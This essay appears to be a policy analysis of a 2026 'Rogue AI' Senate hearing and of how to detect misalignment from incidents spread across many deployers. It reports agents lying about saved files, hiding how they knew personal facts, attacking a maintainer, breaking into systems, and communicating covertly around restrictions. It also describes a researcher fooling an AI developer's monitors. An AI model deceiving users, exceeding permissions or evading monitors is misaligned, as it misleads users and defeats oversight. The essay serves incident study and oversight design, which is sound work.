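On September 30, after three weeks of public argument, the Senate held a hearing entitled "Rogue AI". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the Hugging Face incident, patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents. Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

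The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI developers should face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Liability would give an injured company a reason to sue and perhaps a way to get evidence, but it would not provide an investigator. The day before the hearing, Toh (2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation, in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*. Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits of AI models, because voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026).

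Several bills deal with parts of the problem.

| Bill | What it would do | Would it investigate causes? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act, introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026 | Improve how the government tracks and processes AI incidents and risks | Its stated purpose concerns tracking and processing |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department | It mainly creates a duty to report |
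| Cyber and AI review board bill, reported on 18 November 2026 | Create a board to review cyber and AI incidents | Probably, as that is usually the purpose of such a board |

The first bill's purpose is taken from the American Institute of Physics' record of it, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* describes the second bill, proposed by Moran, a Texas congressman. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, developers would have to report an incident within seven days of discovering it, and the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. The government could then learn about incidents that companies now keep to themselves, but an incident that only a deployer has noticed could still go unreported, because the bill relies on what the developer already knows.

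The third bill comes closest to what Arnold and Llerena want. It followed a series of technology outages and has support from both parties, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. The obvious comparison is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the theft of email from Microsoft's cloud. Its report was unusually frank, but the board could not compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. To do better, a new board would need subpoena power and a secure legal footing. It would also need people and computing power to test a model, because documents and interviews alone would not have revealed much about 1,200 agents.

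### Who could start an inquiry for the advisory firm

The advisory firm could hire outside experts and give them everything it has. They would probably run better replays than the firm's own staff, but they would still have only grey-box access, and the developer would not have to give them more.

The developer could open its records to METR or a similar organization, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. But their incidents were public, had outside victims, and soon drew politicians' attention. One customer's complaint about a fraudulent product puts much less pressure on a developer. METR has also recommended detailed investigations only for the worst incidents, and it would quickly run out of staff if every deployer asked for one.

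A financial regulator can demand records from the firm, and in the EU it may have inspection rights over the firm's suppliers. It could use those powers to appoint an outside expert, but it would have to find one who can test a model, and it would have to persuade the developer that the regulator's remit covers training records. A court can order disclosure in a lawsuit, but the judge will probably be deciding who should pay.

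The firm has the best chance of getting an outside inquiry if it arranges for one before an incident. Its contract with the developer could name an investigator and state when either side can call on them, for example if harmful behaviour continues in replays after the firm has replaced every suspicious document and instruction. The contract should also prevent the developer from narrowing the questions or rewriting the findings. The inquiry would cost far less than the one at OpenAI, since the investigator might read a few hundred conversations instead of 1,300 enormous transcripts. Only a large customer, or a group of smaller ones, is likely to get a developer to agree to these terms.

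A federal body could investigate without the developer's consent, but it would still have to choose its cases. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, including crashes of small private planes. No agency could do the same for every harmful output of an AI model that millions of people use. If it opened cases only above a certain level of damage, it would investigate another incident like Hugging Face's but not one like the advisory firm's. It could also open a case when several deployers report the same unexplained behaviour from the same model. The advisory firm's losses might then be enough to start an inquiry, if someone noticed that they resembled losses at other firms.

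## Detecting misalignment from incidents spread across many deployers

When an AI agent's strange behaviour loses a firm money, other firms may have lost money the same way without anyone connecting the losses. Each firm sees its agent do one strange thing, finds a plausible cause in its own system, repairs it and closes the case. If the real cause was misalignment, the repair may have done very little, but the behaviour may be so rare that the firm never sees it again and concludes that the repair worked.

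A single case can look ordinary. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that claimed to have saved files to disk when it had only kept them in its context window. The user asked it twice to check, and it said it had saved them. The data disappeared when the software shortened the conversation. A company that lost files this way would probably blame its storage or its scaffold.

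### Five cases at five companies

Suppose a model misbehaves in a particular way once in every 200,000 tasks, and 500 deployers each give it 2,000 tasks a month. (These figures are invented.) The chance that one deployer has at least one case in a given month is

1 − (1 − 1/200,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%.

On average, a deployer would wait about 100 months, or more than eight years, for its first case. Together, the 500 deployers run a million tasks in a given month, so they should expect five cases that month. The chance that they have none is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. The cases will usually be at different companies, since only about one month in 40 would include a deployer with two cases.

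This calculation assumes that every deployer's tasks are equally likely to provoke the behaviour, that one task does not affect another, and that somebody recognises every case.

Cases are often not spread evenly across deployers. If only ten of 500 deployers have a set-up that triggers the behaviour, an average of five cases a month will all fall among those ten, and each will have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one in any month. Those ten would notice the problem much sooner than if the cases were spread evenly, but they would also have more reason to blame their own systems, because the other 490 use the same model without trouble.

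The second assumption, that cases are independent, fails when agents can influence one another, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Five cases might then have a single origin. The third assumption, that deployers recognise every case, is probably the least realistic. If they recognise one case in five, they will find only one a month between them.

### How many cases the developer would see

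The developer is the obvious company to collect the cases, because every task uses its model, but it may have records of far fewer than a million tasks. If 200 of the 500 deployers get the model through a cloud company that keeps the records itself, and 100 of the other 300 have zero data retention, the developer has records from at most 200 deployers.

| Records available to the developer | Tasks a month | Expected cases | Chance of at least two cases |
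|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 deployers | 1,000,000 | 5 | 96% |
| The 300 that connect directly | 600,000 | 3 | 80% |
| The 200 of those without zero data retention | 400,000 | 2 | 59% |
| The same 200, if the developer recognises half the cases | 400,000 | 1 | 26% |

The last column matters because at least two cases are needed to suggest a pattern. The cloud company could expect two cases among its own customers, but it would not know about the developer's cases.

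Waiting longer helps only if the developer recognises each case before deleting the conversation. Anthropic's retention rule for Covered Models gives it a larger pool of conversations from those models, but leaves its customers with somewhat less privacy.

### Separating misalignment from other causes

Five similar cases would not establish misalignment. The deployers might have made the same configuration mistake, one attacker might have targeted them all, or the task might be too hard for the model.

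Some of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected fit these explanations better. An agent managing a cryptocurrency treasury sent a stranger about $270,000 in tokens after a manipulative request for a much smaller sum. Google's coding tool Antigravity, told to clear a cache, deleted everything on a user's drive. The first looks like a response to malicious instructions and the second like a misunderstanding, though neither explanation is certain.

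Four kinds of evidence help to separate these causes.

| Possible cause | Recurs in unrelated set-ups | Continues after someone clarifies the task | Agent conceals it | Link to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Only where deployers share the faulty part | Often, until someone repairs the part | Rarely | Unlikely |
| Malicious instructions | Wherever the attacker's text reaches | Sometimes, but usually stops when someone removes the text | If the text asks for it | Perhaps too little training in resisting such text |
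| Inability | On similarly hard tasks | Often | Unlikely, though the agent may give false reports by mistake | Poor results on similar tasks |
| Misalignment | Often, but sometimes only in certain situations | Sometimes | Sometimes | Training may have rewarded it |
| **Who can test this** | The developer, or anyone with reports from many deployers | The deployer, by replay | The deployer from its logs; the developer from the full reasoning | The developer |

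Behaviour that stops once someone clarifies the task can still be misalignment, because a well-aligned model should not need to be told not to break into a stranger's computer.

A deployer can test for inability by showing the evidence to fresh copies of the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. For the unsaved files, it could ask them whether the activity log shows that the agent saved anything. If they usually answer correctly, the agent probably could have noticed its mistake. The deployer can also check whether the errors lean in one direction. Random mistakes should sometimes lead an agent to report failure after it has succeeded, so inability alone is a poor explanation if nearly every mistake makes the agent's work look better than it was.

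Concealment is harder to test without the reasoning trace. In another of Shaffer Shane and colleagues' examples, Google's Gemini mentioned a software tool that a user had worked with. When the user asked how it knew, Gemini claimed to have inferred it logically. Its reasoning trace showed that it had taken the fact from stored personal information and planned to hide this. Someone who saw only the answer would have had little reason to doubt it. The trace could still misrepresent what produced the answer, so a developer should look for the same concealment in other conversations before concluding that the model is misaligned.

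### Incidents that reach public databases

Public incident databases can include incidents involving any company's system, but only if news of them gets out. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the OECD's monitor searches reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also accept reports from the public. If a deployer deletes a bad document without reporting it, the incident is unlikely to appear in any of them.

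Databases that rely on news also favour dramatic harms and can include events in which no agent did anything. OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025), an entry with an AI-written summary, reports Sam Altman's warning that attackers might manipulate the agent. Counting such entries is not a meaningful way to estimate how often agents misbehave.

Sidhu and colleagues also note that it is unsettled whether the same failure by one model in many deployments counts as one incident or many. To detect misalignment, a database would need to record both the individual cases and the model they have in common.

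### Cases that users post online

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to find cases missing from news coverage. They searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. They looked for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned or covert without being both.

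| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a quick check by a cheap AI model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 means that misalignment or covertness is more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The study is therefore good evidence that agents sometimes ignore instructions and mislead users in ordinary use, but it did not find 698 clear cases of scheming.

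In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. This evidence, which only the deployer could supply, made malicious instructions a less likely explanation.

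To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their combined ratings was 0.77. This is respectable, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 because it did best of nine models on those same posts, so its result may be slightly inflated. They also picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas fewer than one post in 200 in the full set scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a score that high to just 0.2% of the other posts, about 365 of the 895 posts that scored 5 or more would be false alarms.

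Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first check rose only 1.7-fold. Greater interest in the subject is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But a popular agent framework, OpenClaw, and several more-capable models came out during those months, and people may have run far more agents. Without the total number of tasks, nobody can tell whether each task became riskier.

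The sample is also weakest for the companies that most need such evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from posting transcripts. A bank's agent, for example, could misbehave repeatedly without anyone posting about it.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR collected a smaller set of cases for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously.

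METR rated each incident separately for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. It found both in 25 of the 44 incidents, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Separate ratings are useful because an agent can exceed its permissions openly, or lie about work it was permitted to do. A deployer that searches only for forbidden actions will miss lies about permitted work.

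None of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if companies had applied it. But an incident can get onto METR's list only after somebody has detected it, so the list was very unlikely to include agents that successfully hid what they did. METR acknowledges that much more severe incidents may have escaped notice or gone unreported.

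The sources also affect which models appear. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more detail, so we can't infer from these counts that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR did not collect reports from companies that only deploy models.

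### What developers' monitors catch

Developers can check far more conversations for misbehaviour than any outsider can. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring: filters that act during a conversation, slower classifiers that examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. The filters mostly screen for harmful content or violations of usage policies. They may miss an agent that falsely claims to have saved a file, because the claim may break no policy and contain no suspicious words.

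The monitors also vary in quality. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's own agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Access to an agent's reasoning can therefore make monitoring much more effective, at least while agents need to write down their plans.

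When a deployer runs the agent, the developer also needs to know what the deployer had permitted it to do. If deployers labelled even a few harmful conversations, the developer could search for others like them, which would probably work better than searching for anything suspicious.

### Searching old logs

After an incident, a developer can go through its stored records. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known break-ins again.

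The search was thorough, but only for one kind of incident. It covered Anthropic's tests, training environments and similar records, so it provides little evidence about customers' agents. It also started from signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that lied about a file on the same computer.

OpenAI's review shows how slow this work can be. The company was still finding incidents two months after it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Reuters reported on 25 September (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). One person briefed on the review estimated that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen by mid-September, and the number was rising as staff went through internal logs. OpenAI expected the review to take months and had notified dozens of outside organisations.

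Outsiders found many of the incidents first, and OpenAI missed some for months. Anthropic, Google and Meta found similar behaviour by their own agents, but only after the Hugging Face incident prompted them to look. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

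These were mostly OpenAI's own agents, used in its research and training, and the company had their logs. Searching for a subtler problem among customers' agents would be much harder.

| Source of evidence | What it covers | Main gaps and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Any company's system, if the incident becomes public | Favour newsworthy harm; miss most quiet repairs |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Posts on X with images or links to chats | Favour dramatic cases and technical users; no total number of tasks |
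| METR's 44 incidents | METR's tests and developers' disclosures | Only detected cases; companies that disclose more appear more often |
| Monitoring of customer traffic | Conversations the developer can process or store | Zero data retention and cloud resale; filters designed mainly for misuse |
| Reviews of old logs | Records the developer still has | Miss whatever the search does not describe; the developer chooses what to publish |

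### What pooled reports could reveal

None of these sources would reliably collect the five cases in the invented example. Deployers could instead send short reports to a shared pool run by the developer or, preferably, an independent body. Each report would give the model version, the scaffold, the tools, what the agent did, and the results of any replay.

Differences between the deployers would then be useful evidence. Suppose all five affected companies use the same scaffold. If half of all deployers use it, the chance that all five would by coincidence is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If only a tenth use it, the chance is one in 100,000. Either way, investigators should examine the scaffold first. If the five companies have different scaffolds, tools and documents, a shared configuration mistake is much less likely, and the model is the main thing they have in common.

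Something like this happened by accident in September. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that six sets of independent investigators had collectively found OpenAI's agents using more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. The messages on any one site could have passed for spam, but together they showed that the agents had repeatedly found ways around restrictions on communication.

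A pool would also show deployers what to look for, as the Hugging Face disclosure did for other developers. It could also help check whether a repair had worked, though this is slow when incidents are rare. If the developer retrains the model and cases fall from five one month to two the next, that is weak evidence of success, because even if the average were still five a month, about one month in eight would have two cases or fewer.

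### False alarms and privacy

Any system that looks for very rare behaviour will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million tasks a month, at most five of which are real cases of misalignment, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms a month. A second check that dismisses 99% of these would leave about 100. If each check also catches 90% of the real cases it sees, people would have about 104 transcripts to read each month, up to four of them real cases.

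That is a manageable amount of work for a developer or an independent body. With the first monitor alone, each deployer would get about 20 alarms a month and could expect a real case among them about once every nine years. Its staff would soon stop paying attention to the alarms. False alarms are therefore a strong argument against leaving every deployer to search alone, but a weaker one against pooling.

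Privacy is a more serious objection. A report can leave out the transcript, but a rare incident may be identifiable from its description, especially if a client has complained in public. Stored conversations can also leak. Seetharaman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, which the agents could reach because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in training. A pool should therefore hold brief descriptions by default and leave the full transcripts with the deployer until several reports match. The deployer would have to keep the transcripts long enough for matching reports to arrive, perhaps six months.

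### Selective reporting and developers as their own judges

A pool of incidents can also mislead if companies choose what goes into it. OpenAI did not at first disclose its agents' takeover of a German wiki, later explaining that it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Anyone estimating how often a behaviour occurs needs to count similar cases, even if their similarity may be a fair reason not to issue another press release.

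OpenAI has since changed its approach. On 16 September it disclosed six incidents and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It also promised to lean towards disclosing incidents whose significance is uncertain. However, two people familiar with its investigation told Reuters that the process was tightly restricted and that company lawyers had shaped it. Reuters had also reported that lawyers discouraged investigators from looking into other incidents, which OpenAI denies.

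Companies that search carefully and report honestly will also appear to have the worst models. A pool should publish how many tasks each company searched and how it searched them, so that readers can tell whether a company reported little misbehaviour because little occurred or because it didn't search enough to find it.

Even an honest developer may misjudge whether its search would have found a problem. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that severe misalignment throughout its models was very unlikely to have gone undetected. It acknowledged that some misalignment might appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected, and that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Such misalignment could be almost undetectable in a developer's tests and still affect a few deployers repeatedly.

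In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If a developer tells a customer that it has found no similar cases, the customer should therefore ask how likely the search was to find them.

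There may not yet be a good way to detect misalignment from incidents spread across many deployers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence behind their judgments so that outsiders can assess it.

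An independent body could also test a developer's search by planting known examples in the logs. If the search finds 60 of 100 planted cases and three real ones, a reasonable estimate of the total number of real cases is five. This estimate is reliable only if the planted cases are about as hard to find as the real ones. Examples based on deployers' reports would probably be more realistic than ones the developer invented, but they would still leave out any behaviour that no deployer had noticed.
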